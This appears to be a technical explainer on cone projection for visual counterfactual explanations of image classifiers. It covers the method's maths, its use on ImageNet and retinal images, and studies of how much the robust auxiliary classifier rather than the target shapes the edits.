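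*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses a robust classifier to correct the errors of a flow-matching image generator, a model that carries noise to a picture along a smooth path. Running the model backwards from real photographs gives half-finished pictures from which it would, in principle, reproduce those photographs. The classifier learns to distinguish these from the half-finished pictures the model makes from fresh noise, and its gradient then pushes the pictures made from noise towards those derived from photographs. On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five lowered it to 3.47. When the classifier was not adversarially trained, its gradients were unstable and further corrections did not reliably help.

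A network trained to estimate the score directly did slightly better, with an FID of 3.45 after one correction. A generative model can therefore replace the robust classifier if the aim is only a better picture. A picture meant to explain a classifier still has to use that classifier's gradient, and the most accurate classifiers are not robust.

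## How can a robust classifier's gradient be used to visualize an ordinary one?

Augustin and colleagues extended DVCE to ordinary classifiers by adding a second network. This auxiliary classifier is robust, covers the same classes as the ordinary target classifier, and has a gradient that people can read. At every denoising step, they turn the auxiliary's gradient towards the target's until the angle between the two is small enough, an operation they call cone projection. A step in the resulting direction should still raise the target's score while adding features that people can recognise.

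### How cone projection works

Let $v$ be the target classifier's gradient and $w$ the auxiliary classifier's gradient for the same class $y$:

$$v=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{\text{target}}(y\mid\hat x_0),\qquad w=\nabla_{x_t}\log p_{\text{aux}}(y\mid\hat x_0).$$

Both classifiers receive the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$, and backpropagation carries both gradients through the diffusion model to the noisy image. The directions within an angle $\alpha$ of $v$ form a cone around $v$. The method uses $w$ unchanged if it lies inside this cone and otherwise replaces it with the nearest point of the cone, which is normally on the side facing $w$.

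To find that point, take the part of $w$ that is perpendicular to $v$,

$$w_\perp=w-\frac{\langle w,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}\,v,$$

and combine its direction with that of $v$:

$$u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}.$$

The vector $u$ has length 1 and makes an angle of exactly $\alpha$ with $v$, so it lies on the surface of the cone. The projection is then

$$P(w)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if the angle between } w \text{ and } v \text{ is at most } \alpha,\\ \langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

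The number $\langle u,w\rangle$ is how far to go along $u$ to get as close as possible to $w$. DVCE scales the resulting vector to unit length before using it, so only the sign of $\langle u,w\rangle$ affects the step.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) prints $v$ instead of $w$ for the case where the two gradients already agree, probably by mistake. With $w$, the formula changes smoothly as the auxiliary's gradient crosses the edge of the cone, because $\langle u,w\rangle u$ equals $w$ there, whereas $v$ would make the step suddenly turn by the angle $\alpha$. The difference hardly matters in practice, since the paper reports angles above 60° in about 98% of gradient pairs, far outside the 30° cone that DVCE uses.

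### A worked example

Suppose that $\alpha=30°$ and that $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then $w_\perp$ is $w$ itself, and

$$u=\cos 30°\,v+\sin 30°\,w\approx0.866\,v+0.5\,w.$$

A small step of fixed length raises the target's log-probability in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the step and $v$. A step along $u$ therefore raises it at 87% of the fastest possible rate. The same step raises the auxiliary's log-probability at half its fastest rate. The target's gradient contributes 0.866², or three quarters, of the step's squared length, and the auxiliary's gradient contributes the rest.

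When the gradients are perpendicular, cone projection is a weighted sum of the two, with weights that depend only on $\alpha$. Two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular in a space with one dimension for each pixel value in an image. Cone projection therefore probably behaves much like a fixed mixture of the two gradients most of the time.

The auxiliary's quarter may still supply most of the visible change. This is an inference from how the two kinds of gradient behave, and the DVCE experiments did not measure it. Suppose later denoising removes 90% of the target's part, because it is mostly faint patterns not found in natural images, and leaves the auxiliary's part intact. Their lengths are then 0.087 and 0.5, so the auxiliary accounts for 97% of the squared change in the finished picture.

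The same imbalance could arise without any denoising, because DVCE takes about 100 guided steps. If the auxiliary's direction stayed constant, its contributions would add up to $100\times0.5=50$. If the target's direction changed at random from step to step, its contributions would mostly cancel, adding up to only about $\sqrt{100}\times0.866\approx8.7$. The auxiliary would again account for 97% of the squared change. Real gradients are less extreme, but in the *GradCheck* experiments an ordinary classifier's guidance pointed in nearly unrelated directions at successive steps. Väth and colleagues also found that cone projection adds meaningful directions even when the target classifier is random, which is consistent with the inference.

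### Does the step always raise the target's score?

Any direction inside the cone is a direction of ascent for the target classifier if $\alpha$ is below 90° and the step is small enough. Augustin and colleagues write that this always holds for the projected gradient, but their formula does not always give a direction inside the cone.

Let $\theta$ be the angle between $v$ and $w$. The factor in the formula is

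$$\langle u,w\rangle=\|w\|\cos(\theta-\alpha),$$

which is negative when $\theta$ exceeds $90°+\alpha$, or 120° for the usual setting. The auxiliary's gradient then points so far away from the cone that the nearest point is the tip, and the correct projection is zero. The printed formula lacks this case and gives a negative multiple of $u$ instead.

For example, take $v=(1,0)$ and $w=(-0.866,\,0.5)$, which are 150° apart. With $\alpha=30°$, $u=(0.866,\,0.5)$ and $\langle u,w\rangle=-0.5$, so the formula gives $(-0.433,\,-0.25)$. Scaling this to unit length gives $-u$, a full-strength step that lowers the target's score at 87% of the fastest possible rate. An implementation could avoid this by omitting the classifier term at such a step or by following $v$ alone.

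Augustin and colleagues also say that the projected gradient does not necessarily raise the auxiliary's score, but the formula implies otherwise. Outside the cone, the inner product of the projected gradient with $w$ is $\langle u,w\rangle^2$, which is never negative. The formula as printed therefore never lowers the auxiliary's score, and it can lower the target's score only in the missing case.

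The missing case should be rare. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 pixel values, and the cosine of the angle between two random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.0023. An angle of 120° has a cosine of −0.5, more than 200 standard deviations below the mean of zero. Classifier gradients are not random, and passing backwards through the same denoiser confines them to fewer directions, but even with only 100 effective dimensions, −0.5 would be five standard deviations below the mean. Both gradients also point towards a higher score for the same class, so anything they have in common should make the angle smaller. The formula would mainly fail if the changes that most raise one classifier's score for the class would substantially lower the other's.

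The rest of the update is a more common obstacle, because DVCE also pulls the picture back towards the original. If $n$ is the unit direction in which the distance from the original grows fastest, the combined update at the usual settings is $0.1\,u-0.15\,n$. It lowers the target's score whenever the cosine of the angle between $v$ and $n$ exceeds $0.0866/0.15\approx0.58$, which could happen once the picture has moved a long way along $v$. The diffusion model's prediction can also lower the score. The claim of guaranteed ascent therefore covers only one part of each step, so the finished picture has to be checked with the target classifier.

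### The choice of angle

A wider cone gives more weight to the auxiliary classifier. The table shows the calculation for perpendicular gradients.

| Angle of the cone | Share of the target's fastest gain (%) | Auxiliary's share of the squared length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 99.98 | 0.03 |
| 5° | 99.6 | 0.8 |
| 15° | 96.6 | 6.7 |
| 30° | 86.6 | 25.0 |
| 40° | 76.6 | 41.3 |
| 50° | 64.3 | 58.7 |

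Augustin and colleagues varied the angle from 1° to 50° while explaining ConvNeXt, an accurate ordinary ImageNet classifier. Their auxiliary robust classifier was the ResNet-50 that Boreiko and colleagues had trained against several kinds of attack. At 15° or less, the edited images often lacked features of the target class, but at 30° or more, every image in the comparison showed them. Augustin and colleagues used 30° for all other experiments because it stays fairly close to the target model's gradient, "as we want to explain the target model and not the robust one."

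The recognisable features thus appear only when the auxiliary contributes a substantial share of the step. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the auxiliary merely removes noise from a target gradient that already contains those features, because then a small correction might be expected to help a little, and the target would still determine what appears. The target may still have some influence, since its gradient makes up three quarters of the step's squared length at 30°. But the researchers chose the angle by looking for class features, so finding them at 30° is no evidence that the target classifier uses them.

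### Edits for three ordinary ImageNet classifiers

Cone projection solved the immediate problem of edits that made no visible change. With the ordinary Swin Transformer as the target, the ladybug became a recognisable weevil (probability 0.99) and the ringlet became a monarch butterfly (0.98). Guidance by the Swin Transformer alone had reached 0.47 for the monarch, and averaging its gradient over altered copies of the image had not produced meaningful changes.

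Augustin and colleagues then applied the same settings to the Swin Transformer, ConvNeXt and an EfficientNet. All three are much more accurate than robust classifiers and were trained on images beyond the usual ImageNet training set. The examples include turning a mosque into a stupa or a church, a pineapple into a jackfruit, and a red wolf into a coyote. In 47 of the 48 examples for these three classifiers, the target classifier gave the intended class a probability of at least 0.89. The exception was an attempt to turn a lorikeet into an African grey parrot, where EfficientNet gave the parrot class a probability of only 0.45.

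The edits for different classifiers are often similar. For the stupa and the church, most of the change was in the roof and towers for all three classifiers. The researchers think this shows that all three rely on these structures. The similarity could also come from the robust ResNet-50, which was the auxiliary classifier for all of them. It is therefore weak evidence about any one target classifier.

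Differences between the auxiliary's own edits and the edits for the targets are more informative. On its own, the robust ResNet-50 adds text to "Granny Smith" apples. No text appeared in the edits for the Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, although the same ResNet-50 supplied the auxiliary gradient. If the auxiliary alone determined the picture, some text should have remained. Augustin and colleagues suggest that training on the larger ImageNet-22k collection may have weakened the link between apples and watermarks, but they call for a more detailed analysis. Boreiko and colleagues had tested other networks by adding watermarks to photographs, but Augustin and colleagues did not run this test on the Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt.

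Edits for both the robust and the ordinary classifiers showed other faults, to varying degrees. Edits towards "tench", a fish, sometimes contained human faces and hands, because many training photographs show an angler holding the fish. Edits towards "bee" added flowers instead of a bee. Edits towards "tiger cat" produced a tiger's face, and the training pictures for that class include tigers, even though tigers have their own class. These edits exposed real flaws in the training data, but they are less conclusive about the ordinary classifiers, because the auxiliary classifier had learned from the same flawed pictures.

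Cone projection still requires choosing other settings well. With the Swin Transformer as the target, the probability for changing a Siamese cat into an Egyptian cat fell from 0.99 to 0.76 when denoising started from a quarter of the full noise process instead of half. The edited picture kept more of the original cat, so it could change less. Running the auxiliary classifier also adds time. On the graphics processor used in 2022, a batch of six edits took three minutes with one classifier and five minutes with cone projection.

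The 2022 evidence for ordinary classifiers consists mainly of selected images and the target classifiers' own probabilities. The FID comparison and the survey of 20 researchers used the robust ResNet-50 as the target, without cone projection, so they don't measure how realistic or meaningful people find the projected edits.

### Cone projection on photographs of the retina

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, tested projected edits with clinicians. The main task was detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Its early signs include microaneurysms (which look like tiny red dots), small haemorrhages, and yellowish deposits called exudates. The researchers wanted to show how a healthy eye would look with the disease and how a diseased eye would look without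 it.

They used 92,745 photographs from 27,926 people and trained an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 to separate normal eyes from those with moderate or worse disease. The ordinary classifier was 92.4% accurate and the robust one 90.0%. Accuracy understates the gap because about 89.5% of the test photographs are in the normal category, so a classifier that called every eye normal would do almost as well as the robust one. On balanced accuracy, which gives the two categories equal weight, the ordinary classifier scored 80.7% and the robust one 74.4%. Because the ordinary classifier performs better, a doctor would have good reason to want an explanation of it.

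Adversarial training on these photographs used an attack radius of only 0.01 in Euclidean distance, a fiftieth of the radius common on CIFAR-10. The network was already robust on ImageNet before this training, so much of the readable structure in its gradient may come from its earlier training.

Ilanchezian and colleagues compared guidance by the ordinary classifier, the robust classifier and the cone projection of one onto the other, again with an angle of 30°. When they added disease to healthy eyes, the ordinary classifier produced no lesions or only faint ones. The robust classifier produced clear, realistic microaneurysms and haemorrhages, and cone projection did almost as well.

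In the opposite direction, all three removed lesions to a similar extent, perhaps partly because noise erases small lesions and the diffusion model can fill the gaps with ordinary background. Removing a lesion may therefore require little guidance. A healthy-looking edit is weaker evidence about what the classifier has learned than an added lesion, which requires a signal about what to draw and where.

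In the 2025 version of the study, Ilanchezian and colleagues repeated the angle experiment on these photographs, using the six angles in the table above. Edits of healthy eyes showed no signs of disease at 1°, 5° or 15°, but larger angles produced meaningful lesions. Edits towards "healthy" worked even at small angles. The threshold is thus about the same as on ImageNet, despite a different auxiliary classifier and a very different kind of picture. These results support the view that the auxiliary classifier is mainly responsible for adding visible features.

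The weight of the distance term, which pulls an edit towards the original, also affected whether the edit changed the classifier's answer. The table shows the percentage of edits that left the answer unchanged at three weights, for 73 healthy and 100 diseased eyes that the classifier had labelled correctly before editing.

| Direction of the edit | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
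| Adding disease to a healthy eye | 0% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Removing disease from a diseased eye | 6% | 14% | 27% |

A smaller weight made the edits more effective, but at 0.2 they visibly altered the blood vessels, which should stay the same for a given patient. The researchers chose 0.5 and acknowledged that the choice between 0.3 and 0.5 was a qualitative judgement. At 0.5, one in seven edits towards "healthy" failed, even though a small step along the projected gradient nearly always increases the target class's probability.

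Cone projection also failed for rare classes. In a version with five stages of disease, the ordinary classifier assigned the target stage a probability of 0.85 to 1.00 when images were edited towards the healthy, mild or moderate stage. For the two most advanced stages, the probability stayed below 0.25, and the edits usually added only a few scattered haemorrhages. Only about 1% of the classifiers' training photographs showed these stages. The robust classifier's readable gradient cannot supply features that neither the classifiers nor the diffusion model has learned well.

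### Tests with clinicians

To test how realistic the edits looked, Ilanchezian and colleagues showed six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers sets of three retinal photographs from the same class, two real and one edited. Participants could view each set for up to 20 seconds. Each person answered 80 questions, half with edits made by cone projection and half with edits made by changing the pixels directly, without a diffusion model.

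Participants identified the projected edits 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), close to the one third expected from guessing. Ophthalmologists spotted the pixel edits in 90.4% of cases and AI researchers in 80.6%. Edits towards "healthy" were easier to detect than edits towards disease, possibly because the diffusion model smoothed the picture or left traces of lesions.

The test included only edits that gave the intended class a probability above 0.5, so it measures the realism of successful edits. The two methods it compared also differ in more than their gradients, and the diffusion model may explain most of the improvement in realism. The clinicians did not rate edits guided by the ordinary classifier alone or the robust classifier alone.

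The results were worse for optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists identified the edits more often than chance in all four categories, and in 66.7% of cases when the edit was meant to look healthy. Cone projection filled cavities in the diseased tissue with plausible texture but did not restore the retina's thickness. Edits meant to show drusen, deposits beneath the retina, had waves that were too regular. The method thus handled small local lesions better than changes to the shape of the whole retina.

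An edited image can look real without showing the intended disease, so for the 2025 version Ilanchezian and colleagues added a test in which five ophthalmologists judged whether retinal photographs showed disease that would warrant a referral. They graded 20 real photographs and 20 edits, with half of each group healthy and half diseased. Their answers matched the label of the real photographs 81% of the time and the intended class of the edits 78% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p=0.6$).

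This is good evidence that the edits contained signs of disease that doctors recognise. However, the test was small, and its confidence interval includes odds of a correct answer less than half as high for edits as for real photographs. The researchers also chose edits that more than five participants in the realism test had taken for real. The most important limitation for explaining the ordinary classifier is that both classifiers had learned from the same medical labels, so a realistic haemorrhage could come from what the robust classifier learned about the disease, even if the ordinary classifier does not use that feature.

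### Medical uses and later methods

Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest using such pictures to educate patients, train doctors and check whether a diagnostic system relies on irrelevant marks such as a hospital's logo. The first two uses mainly require realistic pictures of disease, and the clinicians' results support these uses for early diabetic retinopathy. Checking a diagnostic system also requires that the picture show which features the system relies on, which neither test with clinicians measured. One edit took a little over a minute on average, which is another obstacle to use during a consultation.

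*Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the classifier instead of combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one. It reconstructs an image under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest error. The same model can edit a picture of a melanoma to look healthy, or reduce the signs of fluid around the lungs in a chest X-ray. Using one model avoids confusing an auxiliary model's behavior with the target's, but the method explains only that diffusion model, not a classifier that a hospital already uses.

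*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) keeps the existing classifier and drops the generative model. It first computes causal explanations for images the classifier labelled positive, then uses them to build changes for other images. The paper's stated reason is that generative models need a lot of data, and large, well-labelled medical collections are often scarce. Cone projection needs even more data, because it requires a robust classifier for the same task as well as a diffusion model.

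## How much of the resulting image comes from the auxiliary classifier?

Cone projection combines the gradients of the target and auxiliary classifiers at every step of an edit, so the finished picture may contain features that affect the auxiliary's output but not the target's. To test how much the auxiliary contributes, Farid and colleagues left out the target, Väth and colleagues replaced it with an untrained network, and Augustin and colleagues used different auxiliaries. Their results suggest that most of what people can recognise in a projected edit depends on the auxiliary. The target usually affects the picture too, but how much varies widely between targets and is hard to measure.

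### Leaving out the target

Farid and colleagues recorded the angle between the two classifiers' gradients at 100 steps per image while DVCE edited 100 images. The angle exceeded 60° in 97.73% of the gradient pairs, which they attribute to the large number of pixel values.

Which classifier shapes the picture cannot be determined from the angles between their gradients alone. A projected step normally lies 30° from the target's gradient, so it lies 30° from the auxiliary's gradient if the two gradients are 60° apart, and 60° from it if they are perpendicular. A wider angle between the gradients therefore moves the step away from the auxiliary's. The measured angles do rule out the possibility that the two classifiers mostly agree, in which case it would hardly matter whose gradient the method follows.

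Farid and colleagues' more direct evidence comes from pairs of images, one made with cone projection and the other with the robust classifier alone. The two look much alike, and they call the target classifier's influence "marginal". They see the same resemblance in the ladybug and ringlet edits that Augustin and colleagues published. Farid and colleagues conclude that the changes cannot be credited solely to the target classifier, because the auxiliary classifier is a confound.

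This conclusion is sound, but "marginal" is a judgment based on comparing selected examples by eye. The resemblance shows that the auxiliary classifier could produce these images without the target classifier, but the target may still use the features in them, since two classifiers trained on the same photographs may both rely on a weevil's snout.

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) still called it a key challenge to explain non-robust classifiers without an auxiliary robust classifier.

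### Replacing the target with an untrained network

Väth and colleagues measured the auxiliary's effect on a much larger set of images. They used six trained classifiers as targets and added a seventh, an AlexNet with random weights, whose gradient contains no information about any class. For each classifier, they edited 50 validation photographs from each of six ImageNet classes towards each of eleven target classes. They did this with and without cone projection, and with and without the denoised estimate, which gave 92,400 edits in all.

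Most of their analysis uses the closest target class for each starting class, such as leopard for cheetah or carbonara for mashed potato, which leaves 300 edits per classifier and setting. For each group of edits, they calculated the target accuracy, the share of edits that the classifier being explained assigns to the intended class. They also calculated the oracle target accuracy, the same share according to a classifier that is not being explained.

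The table shows results for ConvNeXt and the random network, all obtained with the denoised estimate. Each number is the percentage of edits that the classifier on the left assigned to the intended class. The auxiliary classifier was the robust ResNet-50 that Augustin and colleagues had used.

| Classifier that labels the edits | Random network, no auxiliary | Random network with auxiliary | ConvNeXt, no auxiliary | ConvNeXt with auxiliary | Auxiliary alone |
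|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (the auxiliary) | 1 | 21 | 1 | 28 | 84 |
| AlexNet (trained) | 4 | 23 | 6 | 36 | 72 |
| Noise-trained network | 1 | 22 | 5 | 40 | 76 |
| Swin Transformer | 0 | 14 | 20 | 54 | 66 |
| ConvNeXt | 1 | 17 | 83 | 95 | 69 |

With the random network as target, the five trained classifiers still assigned 14% to 23% of the edits to the intended class. Without the auxiliary, they assigned at most 4%. Those few cases include any photographs that already resembled the new class and any changes caused by adding and removing noise, so nearly all the rest must come from the auxiliary. Väth and colleagues had expected no meaningful changes for a random classifier and call the result undesirable.

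The effect is smaller for unrelated classes. When each starting class was paired with ten unrelated target classes, such as a cheetah with a pizza, the shares with the random network fell to between 5% and 8%. The auxiliary classifier alone still reached 45% to 54% on these pairs according to the other classifiers.

Without the auxiliary classifier, ConvNeXt's gradient produced few edits that the other classifiers assigned to the intended class. ConvNeXt assigned 83% of these edits to that class, but the robust classifier assigned only 1% and the Swin Transformer 20%. Most of the edits were adversarial examples. Adding the auxiliary raised ConvNeXt's figure by 12 points and the other classifiers' figures by 27 to 35 points. Väth and colleagues conclude that cone projection is critical for producing counterfactuals instead of adversarial examples.

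### The target's share

The same table shows that the target classifier also affects the image. The runs with the random network and with ConvNeXt used the same auxiliary, but every classifier recognised the intended class more often in ConvNeXt's edits. The difference was 7 points for the robust classifier, 13 for AlexNet, 18 for the noise-trained network and 40 for the Swin Transformer.

There is no single correct way to divide the credit, because the two gradients' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Measured with the Swin Transformer, the auxiliary classifier adds 14 points to the random network's edits but 34 to ConvNeXt's, and ConvNeXt adds 20 points without the auxiliary and 40 with it. A common compromise is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. With two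 participants, each one's Shapley value is the average of its contributions with and without the other. Applying this to the table gives the following result.

| Classifier that labels the edits | Points due to the auxiliary | Points due to ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 13 |
| AlexNet | 24.5 | 7.5 | 23 |
| Noise-trained network | 28 | 11 | 28 |
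| Swin Transformer | 24 | 30 | 56 |

The auxiliary's contribution is similar in every row, but ConvNeXt's varies almost ninefold. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which classifier checks the edits. The smaller differences are also uncertain. The robust classifier's figures of 21% and 28% each have a standard deviation of 16 points across the six starting classes, so the 7-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

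ConvNeXt could raise these figures without contributing any features of its own. If its gradient agrees slightly with the auxiliary's, at an angle of 80° instead of 90°, the cosine between the projected step and the auxiliary's gradient rises from 0.50 to 0.64, and more of the auxiliary's content enters the image. In that case, the auxiliary's features appear to the extent that the target also responds to them. The edit would still be informative about the target, but the features' appearance would come from the auxiliary.

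Another experiment supports the idea that the target classifier's gradient affects the resulting image. Väth and colleagues removed the denoised estimate, so both classifiers received noisy images. This hardly affected the auxiliary classifier, and the other classifiers recognised its own edits about as often as before. But it badly damaged ConvNeXt's gradient, and the share of edits that ConvNeXt assigned to the intended class fell from 95% to 37%.

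Damaging ConvNeXt's gradient brought its results much closer to the random network's. The noise-trained network classified 25% of ConvNeXt's edits as the intended class, down from 40%, compared with 22% for the random network under the same conditions. For the Swin Transformer, the share fell from 54% to 24%, compared with 13% for the random network. An intact ConvNeXt gradient must therefore contribute something that a damaged one does not, either its own features or agreement with the auxiliary classifier.

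The target classifier can also interfere with the auxiliary. SimCLR, a network that learns its features without labels, assigned only 45% of its projected edits to the intended class, compared with 57% of its edits made without the auxiliary. It was the only target whose own success was higher without the auxiliary. The other classifiers assigned 7% to 20% of SimCLR's projected edits to the intended class, which is no better than for the random network and in most cases worse. Väth and colleagues suspect that SimCLR's gradient differs strongly from the auxiliary's, which would often make projection necessary. But Farid and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's gradient nearly always requires projection, so frequent projection cannot explain why SimCLR's results differ from those of other targets.

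The distance from the original photograph also indicates the target's influence. Väth and colleagues measured an average LPIPS distance of 0.22 for the random network alone and 0.26 with the auxiliary. The average was 0.25 for ConvNeXt alone and 0.29 with the auxiliary, while the auxiliary alone gave 0.38. Most of the measured change therefore appears even when no classifier supplies information about the class.

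These figures also count against the strongest reading of Farid and colleagues' pictures, that adding a target classifier makes only a marginal difference. If that were true, projected edits should be about as far from the originals, and as recognisable, as the auxiliary's own edits. ConvNeXt's projected edits stayed closer to the originals than the auxiliary's did, and AlexNet classified half as many of them as the intended class.

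### How far to trust the other classifiers

Each classifier that labelled the edits has a weakness. The robust ResNet-50 is the auxiliary, so the method partly optimised the images for it. Even so, it recognised the intended class in ConvNeXt's projected edits less often than any other classifier did. It is also the least accurate of the trained classifiers on real photographs and may miss features that a person would see. However, faint patterns rarely change its prediction. It recognised the new class in 1% of the edits ConvNeXt produced without the auxiliary, which is therefore good evidence that those edits contained few visible features of that class.

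The Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt have nearly the same accuracy, and both were pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset, so they may share vulnerabilities as well as useful features. When ConvNeXt guided the edits without the auxiliary, the Swin Transformer recognised the intended class 20% of the time and the robust classifier 1%. When the Swin Transformer guided the edits instead, ConvNeXt recognised the intended class 28% of the time and the robust classifier again 1%. The high share that the Shapley calculation gives to ConvNeXt in the Swin Transformer's row may therefore partly reflect adversarial patterns that work on both networks.

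Such patterns do not always carry over to other classifiers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon explain in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that adversarial examples aimed at a chosen class are less likely to fool networks with a different architecture. Edits are always aimed at a chosen class, so agreement between several classifiers is better evidence than it would be for an attack that accepts any wrong answer. But Springer and colleagues also use features from robust networks to make targeted attacks transfer better. Guidance from a robust auxiliary classifier could have the same effect, leading other classifiers to assign the intended class to images where a person would not see it.

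Väth and colleagues argue that low oracle target accuracy need not count against the explanation method, because a target whose prediction changes when no other classifier's does must rely on features that are not really characteristic of the class. Learning this should lower people's trust in the target, even if it is highly accurate. That would be useful to know, but it doesn't identify the features. A person looking at the edit sees mainly the auxiliary's contribution, but the prediction may have changed because of a faint pattern from the target.

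### Exchanging the auxiliary

Augustin and colleagues could defend their method on two grounds. First, their cone keeps each step close to the target's gradient. Second, they tested whether the choice of auxiliary matters by editing two photographs with each combination of three ordinary targets and three robust auxiliaries. They report that, for any one target, swapping the auxiliary changed the picture about as little as rerunning the method with different random noise.

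If the auxiliary determined the picture, a new auxiliary would probably change it more than that. The three auxiliaries also differed from one another. When Augustin and colleagues used each one alone to edit photographs towards its own classes, they saw variations specific to each classifier. But they made the comparison by eye, on two photographs, and all three auxiliaries had gone through the same final training against several kinds of attack.

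The test would be weak if robust classifiers all had nearly the same gradients. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, found that networks with different architectures become more alike as they become more robust. They concluded that robust training strongly constrains what a network can learn.

Their method works in four steps:

1. Choose two photographs from different classes, such as a toucan and a cat.
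2. Follow a network's gradient to change the toucan until the network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to the cat.
3. Show the altered toucan to a second network.
4. Compare the two networks' internal responses over many such pictures.

The altered picture should contain only the cat features that the first network uses. If that network relies on tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, and a second network that relies on ears will not respond to it as a cat. On normal photographs, the two networks would seem similar because cats have both tails and ears. In *a better index of similarity*, an article about this work, Jones reports an average similarity of 0.67 among nine ImageNet architectures on normal photographs, and much lower values on the altered ones.

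Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained two ResNets and two older VGG networks on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, networks of both types tended to ignore the same changes to an image. An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one were less similar in this respect.

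*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) qualifies this account. It compared networks using four similarity measures and three image datasets. On altered images of the kind just described, robust networks consistently resembled one another more than ordinary networks did. On normal photographs, this trend was clear for ImageNet but not for CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet.

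Pairs of highly robust networks agreed on the class of normal photographs less often than pairs of ordinary networks did. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns features into class scores. When they replaced it with a newly trained layer, the robust networks agreed more often than the ordinary networks had.

The guidance gradient depends on both the features and the final layer, so robust auxiliary classifiers are probably similar but not interchangeable. The similarity was most consistent for the altered pictures, which are the more relevant comparison because making them also involves following a gradient away from a photograph. Swapping one robust network for another is therefore a rather mild change. None of these studies measured the two robust transformers that Augustin and colleagues used, so it is unknown how mild the change was in their test.

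The exchange test, which swaps the auxiliary classifier, should be paired with one that swaps the target classifier. Let $D_{\text{aux}}$, $D_{\text{target}}$ and $D_{\text{noise}}$ be the average distances between edits of the same photograph that differ only in the auxiliary, only in the target, or only in the random noise. Augustin and colleagues report, in effect, that $D_{\text{aux}}\approx D_{\text{noise}}$. The target can be in control only if $D_{\text{target}}$ is clearly larger than both. If it is just as small, the photograph, the chosen class and the diffusion model largely determine the edit, whichever classifiers are used. Augustin and colleagues' edits for different targets often look alike, as with the roofs and towers of the stupas and churches.

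A stronger test would use two auxiliary classifiers that differ in a known way. One could be trained on photographs in which a class always carries a watermark, and the other on the same photographs without it. If the watermark appeared in the edits only with the first auxiliary classifier, it would have to come from that classifier.

The "Granny Smith" edits come closest to such a test, because the text that appeared with the robust ResNet-50 disappeared when ConvNeXt or the Swin Transformer was the target. This suggests that a target can suppress a feature that the auxiliary favours. However, sharing the guidance with any target also reduces the auxiliary's influence on each step. If the text also disappeared with a random network as the target, its absence would not be evidence about ConvNeXt.

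### Rejecting unsuccessful edits

Väth and colleagues propose filtering out the random network's misleading edits by discarding every edit that the target does not assign to the intended class. This removes all of the random network's edits, because its target accuracy was zero. But an untrained network with 1,000 possible classes will almost never output the intended one, whatever the picture contains, so the rule's success in this case has little to do with where the visible features came from.

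The rule would discard far fewer edits for trained targets: 1% of the projected edits for the trained AlexNet, 5% for ConvNeXt, 10% for the Swin Transformer and 55% for SimCLR. In a comparison by Farid and colleagues, DVCE changed an ordinary ResNet-50's prediction to the intended class in 84% of cases, so the rule would discard the other 16%.

An edit that passes may owe nothing to the target. ConvNeXt assigned 69% of the edits guided only by the auxiliary to the intended class, although its gradient had played no part in making them. Suppose that someone considers it equally likely that an edit came from the auxiliary alone or from ConvNeXt and the auxiliary together. Learning that ConvNeXt assigns the edit to the intended class raises the probability that ConvNeXt took part only from 50% to

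$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.69}\approx 58\%.$$

Rejecting edits that do not change the target's prediction is still worthwhile, because such edits are not counterfactuals. But this test measures only the effect of the whole image, not where any feature came from or how much it mattered, so a low rejection rate is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

An edit can also pass because of a quirk in the target classifier's behaviour near that one photograph. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that this can happen even when the edited picture stays on the data manifold. They want an explanation to show changes that the classifier responds to strongly in general, not just any realistic change that alters the answer.

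A later method by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, changes one component of an image's internal representation at a time and turns the result back into a picture. Their rule for counting an edit is stricter: it must change the real classifier's answer, and it must be shown to change the intended component. For a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, 40 edits involving rail tracks met both conditions. Cone projection does not specify in advance which feature it will change, so the second condition cannot be applied to it.

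Discarded edits can also be informative. If people clearly see a leopard in an edit but the target classifier does not predict "leopard", the visible features are not enough to produce that prediction. A study that shows only successful edits hides these cases. Väth and colleagues themselves recommend evaluating all results, including failures.

### Controls for a careful study

To separate the two classifiers' contributions, a study needs to change one classifier at a time while keeping the photograph, the intended class and the random noise the same. The following four controls would cover the main possibilities.

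| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random target with the usual auxiliary | How much recognisable content appears without any information from a target? |
| Auxiliary alone | Would the same picture appear if the target took no part? |
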